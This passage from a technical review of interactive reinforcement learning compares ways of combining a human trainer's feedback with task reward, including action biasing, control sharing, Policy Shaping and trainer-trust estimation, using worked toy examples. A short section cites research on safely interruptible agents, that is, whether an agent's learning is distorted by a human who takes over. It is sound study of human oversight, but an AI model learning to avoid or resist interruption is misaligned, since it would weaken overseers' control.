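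### Sarsa and the trainer who might stay

Sarsa's values, unlike those of Q-learning, describe the agent's future with the trainer still interfering.

The effect appears if the A–B task is given a starting state where "enter" leads to A with a reward of 0 and "stop" ends the episode with a reward of +6. Suppose the mistaken trainer controls 90 per cent of the choices at B and none elsewhere, and the agent always finishes when it has the choice. Q-learning gives "enter" a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while Sarsa gives it about 3.0 because its estimate includes all the laps the trainer will impose. A Sarsa agent therefore stops and receives 6.

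This is the right decision if the trainer is going to stay. Similarly, Singh and colleagues prove that, for a common family of exploration rules, Sarsa finds the best policy available to an agent that has to keep exploring in that way. But if the trainer is only there to help the agent learn, the Sarsa agent has learned to avoid the part of the task with the highest reward. "Enter" becomes the better choice again only when the trainer's share falls below about 65 per cent, and the agent will discover this only if it still tries "enter" occasionally.

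With Sarsa, action biasing can make the agent alternate between following the mistaken trainer and ignoring them. Suppose the trainer's β stays at 5 and ε is 0.1. While the agent is mostly going back, Sarsa values "back" at about 1.8, because going back usually leads to going back again. This is 8.2 below the value of "finish", and the trainer's bonus is only 5, so the agent switches to finishing. Once it mostly finishes, the value of "back" rises towards 8.0, and the bonus is then large enough to make the agent go back again. With a small learning rate, the agent ends up going back on about 77 per cent of its visits, the rate at which "back" is worth exactly 5 less than "finish". Langlois and Everitt note that Sarsa's equations may have no solution when something modifies the agent's actions, and here neither "always prefer back" nor "always prefer finish" is consistent with the values it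 produces. A Q-learning agent with the same β would go back on 95 per cent of its visits, so Sarsa resists this trainer better.

Langlois and Everitt also describe a version of Sarsa that ignores the trainer. After each step, the program draws a next action from the agent's own policy and uses it only in the update, while the trainer can still influence the action the agent takes. The learned values then match those of an agent without a trainer, provided the agent keeps trying every action. This modified Sarsa still evaluates the agent's own current policy, yet it ignores interference just as Q-learning does. It therefore corrects a common explanation among researchers, that standard Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interference because Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the policy it follows, while Q-learning is "off-policy". Orseau and Armstrong (2016),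 in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had already proved that Q-learning ignores a human who sometimes takes over, and that a modified Sarsa can do so too.

With this modification, a designer whose trainer is temporary does not have to wait for the trainer's influence to fade before Sarsa's values become accurate. Fernández and Veloso avoided the problem by requiring an off-policy learner from the start.

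### How these methods fail

**The bias never fades.** Bianchi and colleagues give an upper limit on the loss from a permanent heuristic, but it covers only one decision, because their proof compares the values of two actions in a single state. The limit is the heuristic's weight multiplied by the difference between its highest and lowest values. In the A–B task, where the mistaken trainer's ratings are 0 and 1, the limit is β. With β = 2, the agent goes back and loses 1.9, which is within the limit. If it makes the same mistake on every visit to B, it loses 1.9 each time. Discounted by 0.81 per lap, these losses add up to 1.9/0.19 = 10, the entire value of the task.

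Fernández and Veloso's experiments show that repeatedly reusing an unsuitable policy can produce worse performance than learning from scratch. Their simulated robot had to find a goal in a set of rooms laid out on a 24 × 21 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching it within 100 steps. When it reused a policy for another goal in the same room, its average discounted reward passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and later stayed around 0.2. When it reused policies for very different goals, the average remained below 0.05 over 2,000 episodes, which was worse than learning from scratch. This average may understate what the robot learned, because it includes steps chosen by the old policy, which regained full control at the start of every episode.

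**The influence fades too fast.** Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a 100-step route and all Q-values start at zero. One-step Q-learning passes the reward back one step per episode, so the value of the first action doesn't change until the 100th episode, even if the agent takes the same route every time. If the human-reward model's share of the choices is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, the model still makes about 13 per cent of them by then. If the factor is 0.9, it makes only about 0.003 per cent, and the agent loses nearly all guidance at the start of the route long before it has learned which actions to take there.

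Action biasing is less affected by a small β. While the Q-values in a state are equal, any β above zero lets the trainer's signal determine the action. This advantage disappears in tasks like Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1 and the values of the actions soon differ. Both schedules also reduce the trainer's influence in all states at once, so later methods let it vary from state to state.

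In 2010, Knox and Stone found that slow, smooth fading was associated with good results. Of the eight methods they tested, three used a weight that decayed exponentially, and all three were among the four that beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures. They didn't compare different rates of decay, so this is only a pattern across eight methods in one task.

**Following the trainer reduces exploration.** Under control sharing, the agent takes no random actions while the human-reward model is in control. If β starts at 2, min(β,1) stays at 1 for 35 episodes. During those episodes the agent tries only the actions the trainer prefers, so if the trainer never recommends "finish", the agent learns nothing about it. Action biasing allows random actions throughout, but they are rare when ε is small, and a purely greedy agent with a large β takes none.

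**The behaviour flips between two policies.** At every step, control sharing chooses again whether the agent's own policy or the trainer's picks the action. Suppose a robot is approaching a pillar, and its own policy goes left while the trainer's goes right. Either route would work, but with β = 0.5 the same policy controls ten steps in a row only about once in 500 attempts, so the robot may veer from side to side until it hits the pillar. Knox and Stone warn that this erratic behaviour also makes it harder for a trainer to give clear feedback, because good and bad actions occur close together. Keeping the same controller for several steps at a time would reduce the problem.

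Action biasing instead combines the agent's Q-values with the trainer's judgement. If the Q-values clearly favour one action, the agent takes it, so the trainer changes the agent's behaviour only when the Q-values are close. Knox and Stone suggest that this gentler influence may explain why action biasing collected more reward than control sharing over whole runs in the 2010 experiments.

### Why optimistic starting values undermine a good trainer

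Optimistic starting values normally help an agent explore, because an action's estimated value drops when it returns less than expected, which makes untried actions look better. In Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiments, Sarsa(λ) without a trainer did best when its Q-values started at 0. That is optimistic because each step gives a reward of −1 and even a good policy needs around 100 steps.

An agent with a trainer most often tries the actions the trainer recommends, so the value estimates for those actions fall first. The actions the trainer would reject keep their inflated estimates until the agent tries them, so the trainer's guidance ends up pushing the agent towards those actions.

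The same thing happens in the A–B task if all Q-values start at 20. Suppose a competent trainer praises only "finish", β starts at 5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent is greedy. Each time the agent finishes, the estimate for "finish" moves a tenth of the way towards 10. After six episodes, the estimate has fallen to about 15.3 and β to about 4.4, which sum to 19.7. "Back" is still at 20 because the agent has never tried it, so in the seventh episode the agent goes back, against the trainer's correct advice.

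If the values start at 0 instead, the estimate for "finish" rises to 1, then 1.9, and so on. The agent finishes every time and keeps doing so after β reaches zero.

Low starting values also preserve a bad trainer's mistakes. With the mistaken trainer and β = 3, a greedy Q-learning agent that starts at 0 loops forever. One that starts at 20 lowers its value for "back" until, after 22 laps, it tries "finish". Low starting values therefore make sense only if the trainer is mostly right or the agent explores enough to discover the trainer's mistakes.

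Knox and Stone responded by starting the Q-values at about −120, because they had observed that a good policy could reach the goal from any state in roughly 120 steps or fewer. Almost all of their eight combination methods did better with this start than with a start at 0. They point out that −120 is pessimistic only compared with a good policy. If the car reaches the goal in 100 steps by following the trainer's guidance, the Q-values of the recommended actions rise above those of the untried ones, which reinforces the advice. If it takes 200 steps, they fall and the agent begins to try other actions. Such a starting value can therefore help separate good advice from bad, but the designer needs to know roughly how well a good policy performs before the agent has learned one.

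## Multiplying the trainer's policy with the agent's own

Action biasing and control sharing both need a weight β, which the designer has to find by trial and error because it has no fixed relation to how often the trainer is right. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) replaced β with the consistency C, the probability that a label from the trainer is correct, which could in principle be measured. Its algorithm, Advise, treats each signal as a label of "right" or "wrong" for the agent's latest action. It derives a policy from these labels and multiplies it by the policy the agent has learned from task reward.

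### From labels to a policy

For each action in each state, the program keeps a count Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any labels arrived, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, this probability is 80% after one net "right" label, 94% after two and 98.5% after three. After one net "wrong" label, it is 20%. Only the difference between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so five "right" labels and four "wrong" ones have the same effect as a single "right" label.

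This formula judges each action separately, so several actions in a state can be right. Griffith and colleagues then assume that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind for each state. Praise for one action now counts against the others, and the probability that action a is the best one is proportional to

C^Δ(s,a) × (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses an equivalent but simpler form, (C/(1−C))^Δ(s,a). Each net "right" label multiplies an action's odds by C/(1−C), which is 4 when C = 0.8. When C = 0.5, the factor is 1 and labels have no effect. When C is below 0.5, the factor is less than 1, so praise from a trainer who is usually wrong counts against an action.

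A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the second formula contradicts the first, which assumes that labels for other actions are irrelevant. Griffith and colleagues replied on NeurIPS's *Policy Shaping* page that Advise can use either formula and that the second extracts more information from each label. If a trainer praises two good actions in the same state, both still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly.

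### How sure the agent is

To combine this policy with its own, the agent needs an estimate, based on its experience, of how likely each action is to be the best one. An ordinary Q-value is a single number with no measure of its reliability. Griffith and colleagues therefore used Bayesian Q-learning (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998), which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value and narrows it as the agent gains experience. The program draws a random value for each action from these distributions many times and counts how often each action's value is the highest.

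Suppose the agent in the A–B task has estimates of 10 for "finish" and 8.1 for "back", each with a standard deviation of 1. "Finish" then has the higher value in about 91% of draws. If more experience reduces both standard deviations to 0.58, this share rises to 99%, although the estimates have not changed.

These probabilities don't measure how much better one action is than another. Dearden and colleagues point out that an action can have a 60% chance of being best whether the difference in value is small or large. Labels have the same limitation, since "wrong" can describe a wasted step or a fatal one.

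One of the method's two update rules also tends to become too certain too early, which can leave the agent stuck on a poor policy. To counter this, Griffith and colleagues added an exploration parameter and tuned it by hand to 0.5 for one game and 0.0001 for the other. Advise removes β, but the learner paired with it in these experiments still needed tuning for each task.

### Why multiply?

Multiplication is the correct way to combine two independent sources of evidence about which action is best. Erskine and colleagues show that, strictly, the program should also divide by the probability each action had before any evidence, but this makes no difference if all actions started out equally likely. If two sources each give "finish" a probability of 80%, the products are 0.64 for "finish" and 0.04 for "back", so the combined probability of "finish" is 94%, compared with 80% if the two were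 averaged.

When the two policies are multiplied, each one's influence depends on how certain it is, provided that C is accurate and the agent is not overconfident. An unreliable source produces nearly equal probabilities for all actions, and multiplying by those changes almost nothing. This addresses the reviewer's further concern that multiplication gives both policies equal weight even if one is less reliable.

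The table shows what happens at B when an agent is 99% sure of "finish" and a trainer with an assumed C of 0.8 mistakenly labels "back" as right.

| Net "right" labels for "back" | Chance of "finish" with one best action per state | Chance of "finish" if each action is judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 96% | 98% |
| 2 | 86% | 98% |
| 3 | 61% | 98% |
| 4 | 28% | 98% |

With one best action per state, three labels multiply the odds of "back" by 64. The odds in favour of "finish" fall from 99:1 to 99:64, a probability of 61%. A fourth label multiplies the odds of "back" by another 4, so the agent goes back most of the time.

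The last column hardly changes because "finish", which has no labels, keeps its neutral probability of 50%. However much the trainer praises "back", the probability that "back" is right cannot exceed 100%, so praise can at most double its odds relative to "finish". Criticism has no such limit, and four net "wrong" labels for "finish" would reduce its chance of being chosen to about 44% even under this formula. The choice between the two formulas therefore matters a good deal when a trainer is too generous with praise.

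### Two assumptions of independence

The calculation treats the three labels as separate pieces of evidence. This is reasonable if the trainer knows the right answer and occasionally presses the wrong button, roughly the situation Griffith and colleagues describe, but not if the trainer has misunderstood the task. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), concede that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If all three labels for "back" come from a single misunderstanding, they should count as one, which would raise the chance of "finish" from 61% to 96%.

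The other assumption is that the labels and the agent's experience are independent given which action is best. This may hold for a trainer who judges each move from knowledge of the task, but it fails for one who judges by results. In the version of Pac-Man that Cederborg and colleagues used, the ghost chooses its direction at random, so a good move can end in death. The agent then lowers its estimate of the move, and if a trainer who has just watched Pac-Man die also labels the move "wrong", Advise counts the same death twice.

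### Whether the task's optimum survives

Advise has no schedule for reducing the trainer's influence. It keeps every label, so the agent can recover from mistaken labels only if its own policy becomes certain enough to outweigh them or later labels correct them.

Suppose the trainer leaves after giving "back" four net "right" labels, which permanently multiply the odds of "back" by 256. An agent that is 99% sure of "finish" still goes back most of the time, but one that is 99.99% sure finishes on about 97.5% of its visits. Dearden and colleagues prove that, under one of their update rules, the estimates converge to the true Q-values and the uncertainty shrinks to zero if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. As long as the assumed C is below 1, a finite number of labels changes the odds only by a fixed factor, so an agent that becomes certain of the best action will eventually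 overcome the labels' effect.

If the trainer keeps labeling, the outcome depends on the kind of mistakes the trainer makes. A trainer who is right 80% of the time and errs at random will sometimes mislabel "back", but the chance that wrong labels for it will ever outnumber right ones by three is only 1 in 64. Even then, later labels will correct the count.

When a trainer makes the same mistake every time, the agent's behaviour depends on whether the labels' effect grows faster than the agent's certainty from its own experience. Suppose the trainer labels "back" as right whenever the agent tries it. The agent has already learned that finishing is worth 10, but the returns it observes after going back vary around 8.1. After ten tries, the labels have multiplied the odds of "back" by about a million. If the standard deviation of the returns is 1, the agent's own odds in favour of "finish"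 are about a billion to one, so it still finishes almost every time. If the standard deviation is 1.5, those odds are only about 32,000 to one, and the agent goes back on about 97% of its visits. Both the labels' effect and the agent's certainty grow exponentially with the number of tries, but in the noisier task the labels' effect grows faster, so further experience doesn't help.

Good trainers can also make systematic "mistakes". Another NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of teaching a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback would guide exploration, and that the agent's learned policy would produce the right behaviour once the feedback subsided. But the early labels remain in the count after the trainer stops giving them. At C = 0.8, ten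 "right" labels multiply an action's odds by about a million. To offset them, the trainer must give "wrong" labels, or the agent's own policy must favour another action by more than a million to one.

### Is any trainer better than a coin toss enough?

Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, the labels alone should provide enough information for the agent to choose the best policy with probability 1, as long as L is above 0 and C is not 0.5. L is the probability that the trainer labels an action at all. If the trainer's errors are random, the claim is right in principle, because the correct labels eventually outnumber the mistaken ones by any margin. A trainer who is usually wrong is equally informative, because the agent can reverse the labels.

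However, labels from a trainer who is usually wrong help only if the agent's estimate of C is below 0.5. If the true C is 0.2 and the agent assumes 0.8, more labels make it more certain of the wrong action. The trainer also has to keep labelling indefinitely, but people tend to stop once the agent behaves well, as Cobot's users did.

After the trainer stops, the agent's further improvement depends on whether its own policy can become certain. Cederborg and colleagues used ordinary Q-values instead of Bayesian Q-learning, with soft-max choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/τ). They kept the temperature τ, which sets how random the choice is, at 1.5. At that temperature, an agent in the A–B task with perfectly accurate Q-values finishes on 78% of its visits, however long it trains. Under the one-best-action formula with C = 0.8, one mistaken label for "back"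 reduces this to 47% and a second reduces it to 18%, and neither figure improves if the trainer then leaves.

With soft-max choice, Advise is a form of action biasing. Multiplying e^(Q/τ) by (C/(1−C))^Δ is equivalent to adding τ × ln(C/(1−C)) to the Q-value for each net label. At τ = 1.5 and C = 0.8, each net label adds about 2.1 points of reward, slightly more than the 1.9 that separates "finish" from "back". As the temperature falls towards zero, this bonus shrinks and the agent's Q-values determine the choice.

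In Pac-Man, a fixed temperature does less damage when a mistake would be fatal. A win earns 500 points and a death loses 500, so the difference in Q-values is then usually far too large for a few labels to reverse. But labels can still reverse the agent's ranking of two moves whose Q-values differ by only a point or two.

An agent that does not model C gains much less from an unreliable trainer. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), the consistency of the feedback affected the agent's reward much more than the frequency of the feedback did. When consistency was poor, more feedback slightly reduced the reward.

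### When the assumed C is wrong

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost, and in Frogger it had to cross a road on a 4 × 4 grid. A simulated trainer provided the labels, using a list of best actions that a person had prepared. Where a state had several best actions, the researchers subtracted 10 from the reward for all but one, to fit the assumption that each state has only one. Advise generally matched or beat the methods that convert labels into rewards.

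To test the effect of a wrong estimate of C, they used a trainer who labelled half of the agent's actions and whose true C was 0.8, then ran Advise with three assumed values of C. They averaged each curve over 500 runs of 300 episodes.

- **Assumed C of 0.55.** The agent learned about as slowly as one without a trainer. Each label multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so it takes about seven labels to equal one label at the correct value.
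- **Assumed C of 0.8.** This was the correct value, and the labels sped up learning.
- **Assumed C of 1.0.** The agent learned faster than with the correct value in both games.

Assuming a value of 1.0 means that a single net label decides the action, whatever the agent has learned. This setting worked well here because the errors were random and labels were plentiful. A single label from this trainer is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority of five labels is wrong only about 6% of the time. With few labels or repeated mistakes, the agent would have no way to overrule the trainer. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when feedback is rare, but they still recommend the closest possible overestimate. That advice suits their simulated trainer better than a person who might misunderstand the task.

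### Twenty-six human teachers

Cederborg and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers, using the formula that treats each action separately and assuming a C of 0.7. The volunteers all watched the same videos of Pac-Man games, played by the experimenters, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move, so there was little doubt about which action a key press referred to.

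A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with each person's labels. The agent always learned to play well in the end, so the researchers averaged the quality of its policy over all 1,000 games to measure how quickly it learned. For comparison, they also used labels from a simulated teacher that knew one winning policy.

| Source of labels | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
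| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People given no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher. They suggest people did better because they could recognise several ways of winning, while the simulated teacher labelled a move as bad whenever its own policy would have chosen differently. The human labels didn't discourage the agent from finding other good strategies, though they weren't necessarily more accurate in general. A simulated teacher that accepted every winning move would have been harder for people to beat.

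The result is encouraging for using Advise with people, but the conditions were favourable because the volunteers had time to think and judged recorded games instead of an agent that was responding to them. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, 24 people without machine-learning expertise trained agents in real time by speaking to them. Each person trained one agent that learned from praise and criticism through policy shaping and another that followed spoken directions such as "left". They gave both agents about the same amount of input, but the policy-shaping agent took longer to train, earned less reward and was more frustrating to work with. *Newtonian Action Advice* also reports that people became more frustrated when an agent followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to be ignoring them. An agent that multiplies two policies will often seem to ignore its trainer, even when it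 is weighing the evidence correctly.

### What silence means

Advise ignores actions that receive no label. The volunteers in the Pac-Man study were silent about 30% of the time, so Cederborg and colleagues examined whether silence could serve as a label too.

Telling people that silence would mean "good" made their labels less useful, as the table shows, while telling them it would mean "bad" made little difference. The researchers also changed how the program interpreted silence, without changing the instructions. Treating it as "good" improved learning and was the better choice even for people who had been told that silence would mean "bad".

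This may show that people tend to be silent when they have no objection. Another possible explanation is that most moves in the recorded games were better than random, so labelling any of them "good" would steer the agent towards reasonable play. When the researchers labelled every recorded move "good", the agent did significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad".

A different group of trainers used silence in nearly the opposite way. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to teach a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from different directions. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and stayed silent after incorrect ones. Trainers usually responded to both in 93 sessions and mostly stayed silent after correct actions in only 6. The researchers had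 deliberately recruited some experienced dog trainers, who often teach through rewards alone. Paid online workers trained the same dog, and in 85% of their sessions they regularly responded to both kinds of action.

No single interpretation of silence suits all these people, so Loftin and colleagues model how often a trainer stays silent after actions they consider correct and incorrect. Suppose these rates are 10% and 90%, and the trainer misjudges one action in ten. The trainer then stays silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones, so each silence divides the odds that an action is correct by about 4.6. If the two rates are equal, silence carries no information and the model ignores it, as Advise does.

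Their algorithm I-SABL estimates these rates during training from the trainer's behaviour in situations where explicit labels have already identified the correct action. In a study with volunteers, it learned the complete task in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. The agents had no task reward, and their actions did not affect what happened next, so the study does not show how well the approach would work as part of Advise.

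### Estimating C during learning

Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during learning to future work. Loftin and colleagues could measure it directly because they knew the correct actions. Their volunteers gave the wrong label about 8.5% of the time and one group of online workers about 3.4%, which correspond to a C of roughly 0.92 and 0.97. These values are much higher than the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed, but the task was very easy to judge. In a new task, the designer can't measure C this way because there is no list of correct actions.

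Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, used the agent's own policy instead. Their "trainers" were sensors in a home, which judged the choices of an agent on a wearable device. The program alternates between two steps:

1. It uses the agent's policy, the labels and the current estimate of C to calculate how likely each action is to be right.
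2. It sets C to the share of labels that agree with those probabilities, and returns to the first step.

Suppose the agent at B is 99% sure of "finish" and a trainer has labelled "back" as right three times. Starting from C = 0.5, the program calculates that "back" has a 1% chance of being right, so it lowers C to 0.01. The trainer's praise for "back" now counts as evidence for "finish". But if the agent is inexperienced and gives "back" a 60% chance of being right, the same labels raise C to 0.6, then to about 0.84, and eventually almost to 1. The agent then treats a bad trainer as reliable because both make the same mistake. The method averages its estimates over many states and actions to avoid relying on a single case like this.

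*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) tested a revised version in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose true values of C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates of C all converged to the correct values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a C of 0.8, which supports the claim that a reliably wrong trainer is informative. Fixing the assumed C at 0.8 severely reduced performance when that value was wrong.

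Erskine and colleagues replaced the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, so that the agent can account for its uncertainty about a new trainer. In their Pac-Man tests, this agent performed well whether the true value of C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. An agent that assumed C was 0.8 did better than this one when the assumption was correct, but did poorly at the other three values.

In the grid-world experiments, each trainer's distribution started with the equivalent of 90 correct labels and 10 incorrect ones. Even with perfect information about which action was right, the program would need about 200 labels from a trainer with a true C of 0.3 before it began to reverse them. A more sceptical starting point would identify bad trainers sooner but make less use of good ones at the beginning, when the agent most needs help.

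All the trainers in these tests made random errors at the same rate in every state. But a person may be right about most of a task and consistently wrong about one part. A single C for that person would be high, so the agent would give nearly full weight to the mistaken labels. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, which could detect such a trainer but would leave fewer labels for each estimate.

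## Deciding when and where the trainer should count

A single value of C gives all of a trainer's labels the same weight in every part of the task. The decaying β of action biasing and control sharing also gives the trainer equal influence in every state, and it reduces that influence on a schedule fixed in advance. Such a schedule works only if the trainer gives feedback early. If β starts at 5 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, it falls to about 0.01 by episode 300, so a trainer who starts then has almost no effect, however much feedback they give.

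Holding β at 5 until the trainer arrives would cause a different problem, because after a handful of button presses Ĥ's predictions would have full weight in every state, including states where the agent already acts well.

In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Knox and Stone (2011) proposed a weight on the trainer's influence that rises where training has recently occurred and falls elsewhere. In 2012 they listed the aims of such a weight. The agent should behave steadily enough for the trainer to judge it, and respond quickly and visibly to feedback. A trainer who arrives midway should also be able to keep the good parts of the agent's policy and criticise the rest. These aims conflict, since an agent that responded fully to the trainer would abandon what it had learned from task reward. They compromised by letting the trainer's influence build gradually during training.

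### A trace of recent training

The program describes each situation by a list of features, f, each between 0 and 1. A feature might be close to 1 when the car is near a certain position and speed, and close to 0 when it is far from them. Each feature has a trace, e, which also lies between 0 and 1 and changes at every time step:

- While training is switched on, e rises by 0.2 × f, up to a maximum of 1.
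- While training is off, the program multiplies e by a factor below 1.

The influence weight in the current situation is

β = c × (e·f) / ‖f‖₁.

Here e·f is the sum of each trace times its feature, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features. The fraction is therefore an average of the traces, weighted by how active each feature is. The constant c is the highest value β can reach.

Suppose there are four features, all traces start at zero, and the trainer spends five steps in a state with features (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0). The traces rise to the feature values. In that state the fraction is (1 + 0.25 + 0.01)/1.6, or about 0.79. In a distant, untrained state with features (0, 0.1, 0.5, 1), it is (0.05 + 0.05)/1.6, or about 0.06. With c = 100, β is about 79 in the trained state and 6 in the untrained one.

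Even at the smaller value, β = 6, a modest difference between two predicted ratings may still decide the action in Mountain Car, because a wasted step lowers the reward by only 1 point.

For action biasing, the module keeps separate traces for each action, so one action can have a large weight while another in the same state has almost none. Control sharing determines who chooses before an action has been selected, so its traces cover only states.

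The older schedule lowered β only between episodes. In the A–B task, the agent using control sharing with β = 1 and the mistaken trainer's feedback never finished its first episode, so β never fell. The traces shrink with every step without training, so β falls even while the agent is still looping, as long as the trainer has switched training off.

If the trainer never switches it off, the traces stay at 1 in the states the agent keeps visiting, and β stays at c. With action biasing and c above 1.9, the mistaken trainer keeps sending a Q-learning agent back, even though its Q-values remain correct. With control sharing and c of 1 or more, the Q-values also end up wrong, because the agent never tries "finish".

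Knox and Stone's aim of leaving the best policies unchanged in the limit depends on the trainer stopping. The traces record where training happened but not how good it was, so a trainer who comes back to correct one mistake also reactivates any older mistakes that Ĥ has stored for similar states. Knox and Stone doubted that anyone could assess the rule's theoretical correctness without brittle assumptions about the trainer.

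### Training an agent that has already begun to learn

Knox and Stone tested the module with action biasing and control sharing. One of them was the trainer, starting either at the first episode or once the Sarsa(λ) agent had a much improved but still flawed policy.

| | Mountain Car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | 500 episodes | 150 episodes |
| Training from the start | 16 episodes | 12 episodes |
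| Later training | 12 episodes, after 20 without a trainer | 8 episodes, after 25 without a trainer |
| c for action biasing | 100 | 200 |
| c for control sharing | 2 | 1 |
| Typical training session | 8 minutes | 15 minutes |

They chose values of c near the top of the range of starting β values that had worked in the same two tasks when β decayed after each episode, so the module still required tuning. Each training session belongs to one run and cannot be reused, so they could do only three runs per condition, or 12 per task.

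Both methods received more reward than Sarsa(λ) alone in both tasks. The advantage was smallest for control sharing in cart-pole with later training, where it still received almost twice as much reward. Three runs are too few to show statistical significance, but the advantage was consistent.

Training from the start gave the highest average reward over a run, as expected. To see whether an agent that has already learned for 20 episodes should be trained as it is or reset first, Knox and Stone dropped the first 20 or 25 episodes of the runs where training began later, and the same number from the end of the runs trained from the start. Both sets then began when training began and had equal length. The agents with prior learning did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite receiving fewer episodes of training.

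Knox and Stone call this result conclusive, which is too strong for an experiment with three runs per condition and a trainer who had helped design the algorithm. Still, it is plausible that a trainer achieves more by correcting a partly good policy than by starting from scratch.

### Weighting the trainer by agreement

Weighting feedback by its quality could reduce a bad trainer's influence before the trainer leaves. In *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, Sridharan (2011) sets the weight by how often the trainer and the agent would choose the same action.

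The program keeps the best few policies it has learned from task reward and one learned from feedback. It measures how closely the feedback policy matches each of the others, then averages the matches, counting better-performing policies more. This average is the trainer's weight. For example, if three Tetris policies clear 100, 60 and 40 lines per game and agree with the feedback policy on 90, 80 and 30 per cent of moves, the trainer's weight is (90 + 48 + 12)/200 = 0.75. The program can also update the weight after each episode, averaging the old weight with the latest match in proportion to the agent's performance in the last two episodes.

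Four people with little knowledge of the tasks gave feedback, on average twice per game of Tetris. Over 20 trials, the agent cleared significantly more lines than both an agent without a trainer and an agent that gave the trainer less weight after each episode. In Keepaway, a simulated soccer exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents, about one in ten feedback signals was deliberately wrong. The agent still kept the ball longer than Sarsa(λ) alone.

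The rule gives the trainer the most weight when the trainer agrees with the agent. The trainer's input adds nothing in those cases, but agreement in familiar states can help by increasing the trainer's influence in unfamiliar ones. The same mechanism preserves the influence of a trainer who is wrong about one part of the task. Someone who is right in 90 per cent of states keeps a weight of about 0.9 in the other 10 per cent, however long the agent trains.

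Whether that matters depends on the size of the rewards. In the A–B task, a weight of 0.9 is too small to overcome the difference of 1.9 between finishing and going back. If finishing were worth 2 instead of 10, the difference would be only 0.38, and the agent would follow the mistaken trainer indefinitely.

A trainer who is wrong almost everywhere loses influence, even if they keep giving feedback, once the agent has found good policies to compare the feedback with. Early in training, the agent may not have found any. If its best policy so far is to go back at B, the mistaken trainer agrees with it perfectly, while a competent trainer who recommends "finish" gets no weight at B.

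### When agreement picks the wrong side

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) deals with the case where there is no task reward to check several experts' judgements against. The experts compare pairs of behaviours, and the program learns a reward function together with a trust value for each expert. It follows experts with a positive value, ignores those with a value of zero, and reverses the judgements of those with a negative value.

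The predicted chance that an expert prefers one behaviour to another depends only on the expert's trust value multiplied by the difference in learned reward. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves this product unchanged, so a model with three honest experts and one saboteur fits the data exactly as well as a model with three saboteurs and one honest expert.

The program starts with a learned reward of zero and equal trust in each expert, so the majority sets the initial direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, it found the right direction every time, but it never did so with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. When the learned reward started with large random values, the success rate with a reliable majority fell to 36 per cent, because the program was comparing the experts with an arbitrary first guess.

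Task reward provides a standard that a majority of trainers cannot override. An agent that weights trainers by agreement benefits from this standard only after it has learned enough from the reward, so a new agent is in much the same position as Hosseini and colleagues' program.

### Judging the trainer by results

Measuring the task's reward directly avoids the detour through agreement. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn which combination method to use from a choice of four: reward addition, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. Each method m has a score w, initially zero, and the agent proceeds as follows:

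1. It picks a method for the whole episode, with probability proportional to e^(5w).
2. It adds up the task reward from the episode, R, leaving out any human reward.
3. For each method, it multiplies together the probabilities with which that method would have chosen the actions actually taken. It divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the method's share of the credit.
4. It moves each w towards R by a learning rate multiplied by that share.

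Sharing the credit lets the agent learn about similar methods from one episode. In long episodes, however, the shares become very unequal. For example, with two actions and ε = 0.3, an ε-greedy method takes its preferred action 85 per cent of the time. A method whose preferred action differs from that of the method in use on only five steps gets about 1/5,800 as much credit.

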